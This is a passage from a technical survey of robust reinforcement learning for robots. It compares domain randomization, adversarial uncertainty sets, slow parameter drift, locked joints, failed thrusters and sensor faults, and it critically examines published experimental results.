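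Grand-Clément proves that if a simulator draws the kernel independently at each step and the agent does not observe the draws, any policy's return equals its return under the mean kernel. This holds because the probability of a trajectory is a product of kernel entries, one for each step, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. If the simulator draws the kernel only once, every entry comes from the same kernel, so the entries are not independent and the averages can't be multiplied this way.

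Redrawing therefore removes the episodes in which conditions are bad throughout. Suppose the chance of slipping on a patch is 0.01 on a clean floor and 0.39 on an oily one, and the two floors are equally likely. If the simulator redraws the floor at each of 20 patches, the robot crosses without slipping on 1.2% of trips, as it would if the chance were always 0.20. If the simulator draws the floor once per trip, the robot crosses without slipping on 41% of trips. The average number of slips is four in both cases, but when the floor is drawn once and is oily, the average is almost eight. Training only with redrawing includes hardly any trips like that.

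Drawing the parameters once is more realistic for a payload or a floor surface, but it makes the problem hard to solve exactly. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard even with two kernels, whether the goal is average or worst-case performance. Domain randomization therefore faces the same difficulty as coupled sets. Engineers accept whatever policy the training finds, usually without a guarantee.

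A policy also needs memory, or a state that reveals ω, to benefit from ω being drawn only once. The policies in M2TD3 use only the current state. Ren and colleagues argue that adapting during the task is too slow for catching, where the robot has to react within milliseconds.

### More weight on the hard simulators

Kim and Sreenath score each simulator by hₖ, the average value of the states it produces from recent states and actions. The adversary's best weights under the KL limit are

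wₖ proportional to ρₖ exp(−βhₖ),

with β as large as the limit κ allows. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and have scores of 10, 8 and 4. A limit of 0.19 nats changes their weights to about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. A limit of zero gives domain randomization, and a very large one puts almost all the weight on the hardest simulator.

This reweighting keeps the coupling, but the rest of the method weakens it. For each training step, the algorithm draws possible next states from the weighted simulators and gives more weight to the bad ones, within a separate KL limit. The value it computes can therefore reflect the heavy payload at one step and the light one at the next, much as in M3DDPG, although the KL limit restricts these switches.

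Kim and Sreenath tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. They trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values and tested from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Outside the training range, the method's returns stayed high, while returns collapsed with ordinary training and declined with domain randomization. Removing either part of the method made it less robust. The tests changed one parameter at a time, so they provide little evidence about how the method would handle a robot that is both heavier and weaker than expected.

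A harder test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg load, nearly twice the quadrotor's mass, on a 1 m cable, with random forces up to twice as strong as in training. EPOpt, one of the methods compared, trains on the share of sampled settings where the policy performs worst.

| Method | Tracking error within range | Tracking error outside range | Crashes outside range |
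|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The new method lost almost no accuracy within the range and had a large advantage outside it. The errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say the rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. Even if 20 is the right number for their own method, zero crashes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The tests did not include flights with a real quadrotor.

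### Catching one ball after training with 200

Ren and colleagues tested on hardware, in a study they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Their robot arm has to use a flat plate to catch a ball that someone throws or that rolls off a ramp. Nothing on the plate holds the ball in place, so a small error in timing or tilt lets it bounce or roll off.

Ordinary domain randomization would simulate one ball per episode. Ren and colleagues simulate N balls at once, which pass through each other and differ in size, friction and bounciness. All of them start in the same state, and the plate makes one movement that has to serve them all. The objective is

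max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ (1/N) Σᵢ r(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, aₜ) ],

where sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state of ball i at step t. A neural network compresses the positions and velocities of all N balls into 64 numbers, and the policy sees those numbers and the current tilt of the plate. On the real robot, the same network receives a single ball.

Each ball keeps its properties for the whole episode, so the set stays coupled. In domain randomization, the policy sees one ball and can tailor each movement to that ball's exact position. Here it sees many balls at once, which spread into a cloud as they bounce differently, so it has to choose a movement that works for most of them. Ren and colleagues prove that this cloud approximates the robot's belief about the ball. Their proof tracks how the belief spreads but doesn't update it when the robot sees the ball again, so the policy trains with more uncertainty than it will face.

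In simulation, with errors of about 2 cm and 10 cm/s added to the ball's measured position and velocity, a policy trained with one ball at a time succeeded in 55% of trials. Training in 50 times as many simulated environments raised this to 73%. A policy trained with the same total number of balls, but with 50 in each environment, reached 89%, so the improvement does not come from extra data alone. Even ten balls per environment helped considerably.

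The hardware test used four kinds of ball and three ramps, with five trials for each combination. A trial counted as a catch if the ball was still on the plate ten seconds after the robot began to move.

| Policy | Catches in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule that follows the ball | 3 |
| Trained with one ball at a time | 8 |
| Trained with 200 balls at once | 41 |

The margin is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. The policy trained with one ball also lacked the separately trained compression network, and the hardware test did not include a one-ball policy with that network. In simulation, a one-ball policy with the network was about as fragile under noise as the one without it, which suggests that the number of training balls made most of the difference. Success also varied with the ball, from 7 to 13 catches in 15 trials.

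The policy trained with one ball struggled mainly with measurement noise on the real robot, where it moved jerkily and often knocked the ball off the plate. Ren and colleagues randomized ball properties but not measurement noise. Training with a range of balls still helped with noisy measurements, apparently because it made the policy move more smoothly. A policy can thus be robust to shifts outside the set it trained on, but we cannot predict from the set how far that robustness extends.

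One movement can also handle only so much variation. Ren and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable if the balls drift too far apart. Catching absorbs energy, which tends to bring the balls back together, but the researchers expect the method to struggle with throwing, where small differences grow.

### Shifts without a parameter

A set drawn in simulator parameters contains only kernels that some setting of the simulator can produce. Tanabe and colleagues explicitly assume that the real environment matches some ω in Ω and stays fixed during an episode. They give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another. If the real environment has a feature with no parameter, widening the ranges will not add it, although changing another parameter can sometimes approximate its effect, as when a less bouncy ball is used to model a soft plate.

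In the catching study, Ren and colleagues kept training stable by switching off all collisions between the balls and the robot except those with the plate. In the hardware test, all three catches by the hand-written rule happened because the ball got stuck between the plate and the robot's finger. No combination of size, friction and bounciness could have produced this in the simulator. The missing contact helped the robot here, but a simulator that leaves out contacts will leave out harmful ones too. Ren and colleagues also attribute some of the failed catches to delays in tracking the ball, and they did not randomize this delay.

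A designer can define a ball around the transition kernel without naming a cause of the shift. The method in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot et al., 2024) draws several possible next states from a noisy simulator and continues training from the worse ones more often, which approximates the worst kernel in a KL ball. A pole-balancing controller trained this way at a single noise level did better when the noise changed than one trained with domain randomization over different noise levels. But the method can choose only among next states that the simulator produces, so it could not have produced the case of the ball trapped behind the plate either.

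## Dynamics that drift, wear or break during use

Training in a simulator usually keeps each parameter fixed for an episode or lets an opponent change it at every step. Robots in service often change in ways that fit neither description. Tyres wear down over months, and a gearbox may seize suddenly during use and stay seized.

Let ωₜ be the parameters at step t. Each kind of change then corresponds to a different limit on the adversary.

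| Change | Example | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | A payload of unknown mass | Pick ω once, before the start |
| Slow drift | Wearing tyres | Move ω by at most L at each step |
| Lasting break | A seized joint | Pick one fault and the step at which it begins |

A rectangular adversary can change the dynamics more freely than drift, wear or breakage can, because it can lock a joint only when the robot needs to move it.

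### An adversary that cannot see the state

An adversary that picks a new kernel after seeing the current state has the full power of the rectangular extension, as described earlier. Grand-Clément also studies a weaker adversary, which knows all the earlier states and actions but must choose the whole kernel before seeing the current state. This weaker adversary suits causes of change that affect the whole environment at once, such as the weather.

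Even this adversary can gain by switching. In one of his examples, a process moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The set contains a kernel that always sends the process to the first state, a kernel that always sends it to the second, and all mixtures of the two. If the process starts in the first state, an adversary that alternates between the two kernels makes it move at every step, so it earns nothing. An adversary restricted to one kernel could not push the return below about 50 at γ = 0.99.

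The adversary can time its switches without seeing the state because it knows where each kernel leads. When outcomes are random, it has only a belief about the state, like an agent in a POMDP. Grand-Clément proves that the adversary's best response to a memoryless policy depends only on that belief.

His next example shows what the agent can gain. A robot must leave a building by one of two doors. It starts at the doors or in a corridor one step away, with equal probability. In the first environment the left door is open, and water fills the corridor and ruins any robot there. In the second the right door is open and the corridor is dry. Trying a closed door ends the attempt. With γ = 0.5, getting out is worth 1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second.

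Let z be the probability that a robot at the doors tries the left one at the first step. If the adversary begins with the first environment, the expected return is z/2. If it begins with the second, a robot at the doors gets out with probability 1 − z, and a robot in the corridor reaches the doors. The adversary now knows where the robot is and can pick again, so the robot should choose between the doors at random. The expected return is

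(1 − z)/2 + ½ × ½ × ½ = 5/8 − z/2.

The two returns are equal at z = 5/8, which gives the best guarantee, 5/16. This policy needs a clock because it uses a different probability at the second step, but it does not use past observations. A robot without a clock must use the same probability at both steps. Its best choice is 3/5, which guarantees 3/10.

The same building gives different guarantees against other adversaries.

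| Adversary | Best guarantee without clock or memory | Best guarantee with both |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at every step, after seeing the state | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Picks at every step, before seeing the state | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| Picks once | 0.30 | 0.375 |

If the adversary picks the environment only once, a robot that comes through the corridor undamaged knows that the right door is open. If the adversary can pick again, the same observation is useless, because the environment may change before the robot tries a door.

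### When learning on the job pays

Grand-Clément concludes that there is "no value in learning" against adversaries that see the state and can choose again. In their work on the foundations of robust reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of what the agent and a rectangular adversary may know and how they may choose. The robust update gives the right value in 31. In the other five, the agent can use more information about the past than the adversary can, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's ability to learn what the adversary has chosen.

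For an adversary that picks the kernel once, they propose a policy that explores, estimates the kernel and then exploits the estimate. They prove that this policy approaches the best possible performance as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows. For example, a robot needs a few movements to find out how heavy a payload is, which is little time if it then carries the payload all day.

As described earlier, memory does not improve the guarantee over a convex s-rectangular set, even if the adversary picks the kernel once and it stays fixed. Such a set contains a kernel so bad that even an agent that knew it from the start could do no better than the robust guarantee. Learning may still help when the real kernel is milder, but a designer who considers only the worst case has no reason to give the robot a memory. Memory can improve the guarantee when the set contains only lasting faults, because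 a joint that failed to move a second ago will also fail to move on the next command.

Memory also makes the choice of adversary matter more when the task has a constraint. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies tasks in which the agent must also keep a second total within a limit. It gives an example of a policy that exactly meets the limit under any fixed kernel in the set but violates it when the adversary can respond to the history. The paper's guarantees hold against the responsive adversary, so they are conservative for a robot whose dynamics never change.

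Giving the adversary too little freedom is also a mistake. Driving a gearbox hard heats it, which changes how it behaves later. If the designer's state leaves out the gearbox's temperature, the environment seems to respond to the robot's history. Wang and colleagues suggest a history-dependent adversary for cases like this, where the real system has hidden variables that the simulator lacks.

### A limit on the speed of change

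Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, define a set for slow drift. The adversary may change the parameters at every step, but only by a limited amount:

‖ωₜ₊₁ − ωₜ‖ ≤ L.

With L = 0 the parameters stay fixed, and with a large enough L the adversary can pick any allowed value at every step. For values of L in between, information about the parameters goes out of date gradually, since a measurement of ω that was exact k steps ago is still accurate to within kL.

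What the adversary can do next depends on where the parameters are now, so the robust value is a function of both the state and the parameters:

new V(s, ω) = max over π(· | s, ω) of { min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′, ω + b) ] },

where the simulator draws s′ with parameters ω + b. Zouitine and colleagues prove that this update converges. As with the drone's wind, adding the parameters to the state removes the difficulty of coupling if the robot can observe them.

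Robots often cannot observe their own friction or mass, so Zouitine and colleagues train three kinds of policy. The "oracle" policy sees ω. The "stacked" policy sees the previous state and action as well as the current state, which may be enough to estimate ω roughly. The plain policy sees only the current state. For the last two they cannot guarantee convergence, but they prove that the robust return changes by at most

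γL_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ)

per step, where L_P and L_r limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards change per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound is weak. At γ = 0.99, with L_P = 0.001 and constant rewards, it allows a change of 9.9 per step. Returns can only lie between 0 and 100, so the bound says nothing after about ten steps.

### Testing policies against drift

Zouitine and colleagues tested the method on five walking, hopping and standing robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot had three uncertain parameters, such as torso mass, thigh mass and floor friction. They scaled each parameter to range from 0 to 1 and set L to 0.001.

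They added the speed limit to M2TD3 and to a version of RARL whose adversary picks parameters. The table lists these as TC-M2TD3 and TC-RARL, with "TC" for "time-constrained". They trained each policy for five million steps, using ten random seeds. Then they trained a new adversary against each finished policy, under the same speed limit, to find the policy's worst case under drift. For the static tests, they ran each policy on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings.

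The scores are averages over the five robots. Each robot's scores are scaled so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained only at the nominal parameters, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst case under drift | Static worst case | Static average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-M2TD3, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| TC-M2TD3, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| TC-M2TD3, plain | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| TC-RARL, plain | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
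| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under drift, plain TC-M2TD3 scored 2.90 (standard deviation about 0.4) and domain randomization scored 1.47 (about 0.5). In the static worst case, TC-M2TD3 scored 1.02, which is no clear gain over M2TD3 because the standard deviations were 0.68 and 1.01.

The scores make the differences in return look larger than they are, because they measure only the improvement over TD3. On the hopping robot, TC-M2TD3 scored 5.16 against M2TD3's 1, but its return was only about 2.2 times as high (2,511 against 1,120). TC-M2TD3's unscaled return was 13% to 53% higher than domain randomization's on four robots and about equal on the fifth.

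The clearest evidence that the speed limit itself helps comes from RARL, which scored −0.08 without the limit and 1.46 with it. The comparison with M2TD3 is harder to interpret because M2TD3 already keeps its parameters fixed during an episode, whereas the new method lets the adversary change them. Zouitine and colleagues also replaced M2TD3's list of candidate parameters with a neural network adversary, which may account for some of the difference.

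Letting the oracle policy see the parameters helped less than one might expect, and the stacked policy did worse than the plain one. This ranking depends heavily on the humanoid, where results varied a lot between seeds. Without the humanoid, the averages are 3.41 for the oracle policy, 2.98 for the stacked one and 2.62 for the plain one, which is the order one would expect if more information helps.

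This drift is also much faster than most wear. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a parameter can cross its whole range in one episode. On one robot, floor friction can range from 0.25 to 10 times its normal value. A separate test moved the parameters steadily from a random starting point to a corner of the set, which resembles wear because the change never reverses. Plain TC-M2TD3 again beat domain randomization on four of the five robots.

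Zouitine and colleagues point out that the method needs known parameters during training and assumes they stay within the chosen ranges. Theoretical work on drift has continued. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026), for example, bounds how sharply the best achievable return can differ between nearby states at any point in a drift. But no later study seems to have tested the speed limit on a real robot.

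### Joints that lock and stay locked

A lasting break needs a different set, because a joint can go from working to seized in a single step. Let f be a fault from a list and P_f the kernel after it occurs. If the robot can see the fault, the robust value before any break satisfies

V(s, ok) = max over a of min { Q(s, a, ok), min over f of Q(s, a, f) },

where Q(s, a, f) is the value of taking action a under P_f and continuing with the same fault, and Q(s, a, ok) is the value if nothing has broken yet. This resembles a deviation limit of one, but here a single deviation is permanent. The computation needs one copy of the states for each fault. If the robot has to infer the fault, the problem becomes a robust POMDP and is much harder.

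Engineers train agents on simulated faults and let a neural network infer the fault. *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, Aikins and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer when one joint had failed permanently or worked only intermittently. The arm succeeded in 93.6% of trials on average.

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Jo and colleagues locked one joint of a simulated seven-joint arm and ran 2,000 episodes for each joint, over 40 tasks. They also built J-PARC, a small add-on network that estimates which joint is faulty from the arm's recent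 movements and corrects the VLA's commands. With no fault, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes.

| Locked joint | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Mean | 48.4% | 55.2% |

These results show a problem with worst-case objectives. If the set contains a lock on joint 1, the worst case is zero for both policies, so they score the same even though J-PARC helps with every other joint. A designer who uses a worst-case objective has to leave out faults that do occur but make every policy fail, and handle them in another way, such as stopping the robot.

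Jo and colleagues also trained π0.5 with RobustVLA, another team's method meant to help a model withstand disturbances, including noise in its actions. With a locked joint, the resulting model succeeded in 47.5% of episodes, slightly fewer than the ordinary model. A set that varies the commands, like the action-robust sets described earlier, evidently does not prepare a policy for a changed body. Knowing which joint was locked was not enough either, since a standard geometric method that used this information to adjust each movement averaged 46.8%.

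In another experiment, Jo and colleagues locked a joint for some number of steps, then released it and let the VLA finish the task. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the VLA succeeded, because the arm had drifted away from the positions in the VLA's training data and the VLA often could not recover. A temporary fault can therefore cause a task to fail even after the fault ends, and a robot that adapts late may gain little from identifying the fault correctly.

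In an ablation over the five joints in J-PARC's training data, π0.5 alone averaged 66.7%. A correction based only on the current state and planned actions raised this to 71.1%. Adding the fault estimate and the recent history raised it to 76.2%, so memory accounts for about half of the gain.

J-PARC was trained only on locked joints but also helped with stiff ones. When Jo and colleagues multiplied a joint's friction by 300, J-PARC raised average success from 55.1% to 59.2%. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) tested a joint whose failures they had left out of training. Their network compares each joint's commands with its movements over the last 16 steps to estimate how much of a commanded movement the joint can still produce. The same network handles every joint, so what it learns from one can apply to another.

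Khoshnazar and colleagues trained the policy with locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 and tested it with a lock on joint 2. Success over 28 simulated tasks rose from 24.8% to 59.3%. A network of similar size that read the history of the whole arm at once scored 17.4 points lower than theirs. The training uncertainty set did not include a lock on joint 2, but the policy handled it fairly well because the fault resembled the training faults once the network represented it in terms of commands and responses. The robust guarantee does not account for this kind of generalization.

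### Thrusters that fail together

*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulates a floating platform with eight thrusters, up to four of which can weaken, stop working or jam open. To succeed, the platform must reach a point up to 3 m away and stay within 5 cm of it for 50 steps.

During training, a second network called a critic estimates how well the policy is doing. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez gave the critic information about the true faults but gave the policy only the platform's position and motion relative to its target. The finished robot runs the policy without the critic, so it needs no fault sensors. The table gives success rates with four failed thrusters.

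| Policy | Faults present from the start | Faults begin at step 100 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| No memory, critic sees faults | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| Memory, critic sees faults | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Memory, policy and critic see faults | 82.4% | 75.5% |

The policy with memory performed much closer to the policy that sees the faults than to the unprepared one, but memory accounted for little of this. The policy that sees the faults scored 16 points higher than the one without memory, and adding memory closed only 3.8 points of that gap. Policies with memory but an ordinary critic succeeded at most 4.0% of the time, even though they trained on the same faults.

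A lasting fault therefore makes memory useful only to the extent that different faults call for different actions. A policy can correct a drift to the left by pushing right, whichever thruster has failed. Information about the faults helped most when thrusters died completely. With four dead thrusters, the policy with memory succeeded 52.2% of the time and the one that observed the faults directly succeeded 80.1% of the time. With four weakened thrusters, the rates were 96.2% and 98.8%.

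### Adaptation on real machines

The evidence from hardware is more limited. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez cite a 2025 study by Hamamatsu and colleagues, whose learned controller brings faulty underwater robots back to the surface without identifying the fault. It worked on three robot designs and succeeded in 85.7% of real trials.

Jo and colleagues tested J-PARC on a real arm that had to pick up a bowl and put it down elsewhere. With joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial on its own but succeeded in most trials with J-PARC. For this test they trained J-PARC on corrections for the real arm, so the faults were not new to it. They left out the other joints because locking them made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk. Khoshnazar and colleagues also demonstrated recovery on a real seven-joint arm.

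Walking robots have less time to adapt, because a fall can end the task. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot whose motors can suddenly lose power. A robot this heavy cannot prevent a fall with the rapid steps that smaller robots use. The policy infers the fault from a short history of joint angles, body motion and its own commands, and it can change the timing of the robot's steps as well as its joint positions. In training, the fault begins at a random moment in the episode. The real robot kept walking on flat ground after a joint lost all its torque. The team tested uneven ground only in simulation, where the policy received the true terrain heights with a little added noise.

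Gravina's and Khoshnazar's teams created the faults in software, by scaling down the torque command or holding a joint still. This protects the robot and makes trials repeatable, but the fault on the real machine is then the same one the simulator contained. A gearbox that seizes from physical damage may slip first, overheat or shake the arm, and an uncertainty set built from clean locks and power losses leaves those faults out.

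## Sensor faults that persist or strike together

Unlike a locked joint, which changes the effect of a robot's commands, a broken sensor changes only the robot's observations. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) simulates an arm whose shoulder sensor always reports −1.5 radians, wherever the joint is. The motors and links work as before, so the transition kernel is the same.

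A standard robust MDP cannot represent this fault, because its uncertainty set varies only the transition kernel. The adversary can make the arm heavy, weak or slippery, but the policy always observes the true shoulder angle.

### Replacing actions instead of readings

One reply is that a wrong reading does no harm until it leads to a wrong action. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly treats an agent with altered observations as one that sees correctly but follows a different policy. On this view, an adversary that replaces actions, as in the action-robust sets described earlier, could imitate any sensor fault.

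This works only if the adversary can use any action the policy might take on a false reading, and can do so whenever the sensor is wrong. An adversary that takes over 10% of steps at random resembles a sensor with occasional glitches. A stuck sensor can mislead the robot at every step, but this adversary has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of controlling 20 steps in a row.

If the adversary controls every step, the set includes the stuck sensor, but the policy's own choices no longer have any effect. All policies then have the same worst case. A designer could instead limit the adversary to

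A_π(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ is a reading that the sensor could give in state s }.

This set depends on the policy. If a robot's policy never exceeds walking pace, no false reading will make the robot go faster than that, but a set of kernels fixed in advance would still let the adversary make it go faster. To account for the policy's response, the model has to let the adversary choose readings.

### A bounded error at every step

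The state-adversarial MDP does this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, define it as an ordinary MDP with an additional set B(s), which lists the states that the sensor may report when the true state is s. Each step has three parts:

1. The adversary sees the true state s and picks a reading ŝ from B(s).
2. The agent sees only ŝ and draws an action a from π(· | ŝ).
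3. The environment moves to a next state drawn from P(· | s, a), which depends on the true state.

Usually B(s) is a small ball,

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε }.

Against a fixed policy without memory, the adversary again faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the readings. The agent's problem is harder because, against a fixed adversary, it faces a POMDP and its best policy may need memory.

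Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, where the adversary can shift the reported position by one cell. The ordinary optimal policy then repeatedly leads the agent into traps. A POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminates the adversary's effect. Such solvers can handle only fairly simple environments, so for larger tasks they alternated between training an adversary and training a neural network with memory.

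The experiments covered four simulated walking and running robots and allowed an error of 0.05 to 0.15 in every number the robot observes. The table gives average returns. The robust policy has memory and a penalty for reacting sharply to small changes in its readings. The last column for this policy shows the worst result from six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary policy, correct readings | Ordinary policy, random errors | Ordinary policy, learned adversary | Robust policy, correct readings | Robust policy, worst attack |
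|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Random errors reduced the Ant robot's return by about 7%, while errors of the same maximum size chosen by an adversary made it run backwards. A designer who expects only random noise would therefore be far too cautious if they used this uncertainty set. Memory helped only when the policy was also trained against the adversary. On HalfCheetah, a policy with memory but ordinary training fell to a return of −886. The attacks did not include a constant bias or a frozen reading, so the experiment does not show how these policies would handle those common sensor faults.

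### Errors that last

Many sensor faults follow simple patterns. Let x be the true value and z the reading.

| Fault | Reading | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | z = x + a new random error at each step | Usually small |
| Bias | z = x + b | Constant |
| Drift | z = x + ct, where t is the time since the fault began | Grows with time |
| Freezing | z = the value of x when the fault began | Grows as the robot moves away from that value |
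| Blackout | z = 0, or a black image | Depends on x |

A ball suits the first pattern best. Suppose a joint turns from 0 to 1.5 radians at 0.01 radians per step, and its sensor freezes at the start. A ball with ε = 0.05 includes the frozen reading for only the first five steps. A ball with ε = 1.5 includes it for the whole movement, but when the joint is near 0.75 radians, it also allows a reading of −0.75 at one step and 2.25 at the next. A frozen sensor never jumps, and a policy prepared for such jumps can hardly use the sensor.

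Large balls also remove the benefit of testing a sensor. Suppose a robot must line up with a charging plug to within 5 cm, and its position sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm to either side. The robot can first touch a wall whose position it knows and compare that position with the sensor's reading. Docking is worth 1, or 0.95 if the robot spends time on the test first.

| Plan | Guarantee if the error is the same everywhere | Guarantee if the error can differ from place to place |
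|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Correct by 5 cm to the left or right, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Touch the wall, then correct by the measured error | 0.95 | 0 |

A constant bias is the same in every state, as the steady wind was for the drone. The state-adversarial MDP doesn't require this, because the adversary picks from B(s) separately in each state. It can report the wall 10 cm too far left in one state and the plug 10 cm too far right in another. A constant bias can't produce both errors, so the test can mislead us about how well an agent handles one.

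*REDACT* (2026), which studies walking robots with depth cameras, discusses a method whose guarantee covers any corruption inside a patch of the image, provided that the designer can limit the patch's size. This limit is hard to choose because noise, obstructions and unfamiliar terrain can affect anything from a corner to the whole image.

### Missing readings and outdated ones

An outdated reading can do more harm than a missing one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in π0.5 and in GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. Each robot arm had one camera that viewed the scene and another on its wrist. They either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the moment the fault began. The other camera and proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position, kept working.

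The table covers faults that last a whole episode. The simulations ran 150 episodes per condition on tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation problems. The last column comes from a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl.

| Fault | π0.5, success in simulation | GR00T, success in simulation | π0.5, simulated episodes in which it moved other objects | π0.5, success on the real arm |
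|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 44.7% | 14.0% | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 7.3% | 39.3% | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 0% | 42.7% | 0 of 10 |

Freezing a camera's image was worse than blacking it out in every simulated comparison, and on the real arm it was worse for the scene camera. With ten trials per condition, the difference between nine and five successes could be chance. Success rates also don't show differences in physical risk. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of episodes when the wrist camera's image was black and in 82.0% when it was frozen.

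The robot's commands changed as one would expect from the frozen joint sensor. During the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist image, the direction of movement was almost the same as with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were unrelated, because the arm had moved and the image no longer matched its surroundings. A black image often changed the commands at once.

The order was different for dropped objects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in six episodes (4.0%) with a black image and three (2.0%) with a frozen one. With so few drops, this is weak evidence that blackout is worse for holding objects.

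Training π0.5 on blacked-out cameras partly prepared it for frozen ones. When Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of the training samples, success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera. They also tried replacing the faulty image with an average of normal images, which requires no retraining. With a black scene camera, this raised π0.5's success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also doubled the share of episodes in which the model moved other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%, which an objective that rewards only success would not penalize.

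A real walking robot in *PROOF* (2026) also coped better with a missing image than with an outdated one. When its operators replaced the depth image with zeros, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials, on flat ground and on stairs. When they instead blurred the image by mixing each frame with earlier ones, it succeeded on stairs in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. An image of zeros is probably easier to recognize as a fault than a plausible but slightly outdated image.

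Wrong proprioception can be worse still. In *PredVLA*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) built a small policy that predicts its own sensor readings and uses the prediction errors to correct its internal state. In simulation, they replaced some of its recent readings with readings from an unrelated episode. Replacing half of the camera readings changed success by less than five percentage points in each of three groups of tasks. Replacing a quarter of the proprioceptive readings lowered it by 5.7, 4.4 and 49.7 points. In the third group, switching off all sensory correction lowered success by only 12.2 points, so the policy did much better with no correction than with correction based on some false readings.

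These results do not give a general ranking of sensors. PredVLA can complete most of the simpler tasks from its internal predictions alone, which makes it unusually tolerant of bad images. For π0.5 and GR00T, the wrist camera was essential. When Suh and colleagues removed only the objects from the wrist image, success fell to between 0% and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed the objects.

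### Finding the faulty sensor

A persistent fault gives the robot time to identify it. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. A constant bias of 0.3 radians per second in the sensor that measures turning stopped the robot from walking properly in all 16 trials. Ziegler and colleagues left the walking policy unchanged and added a monitor that receives only the policy's inputs and outputs.

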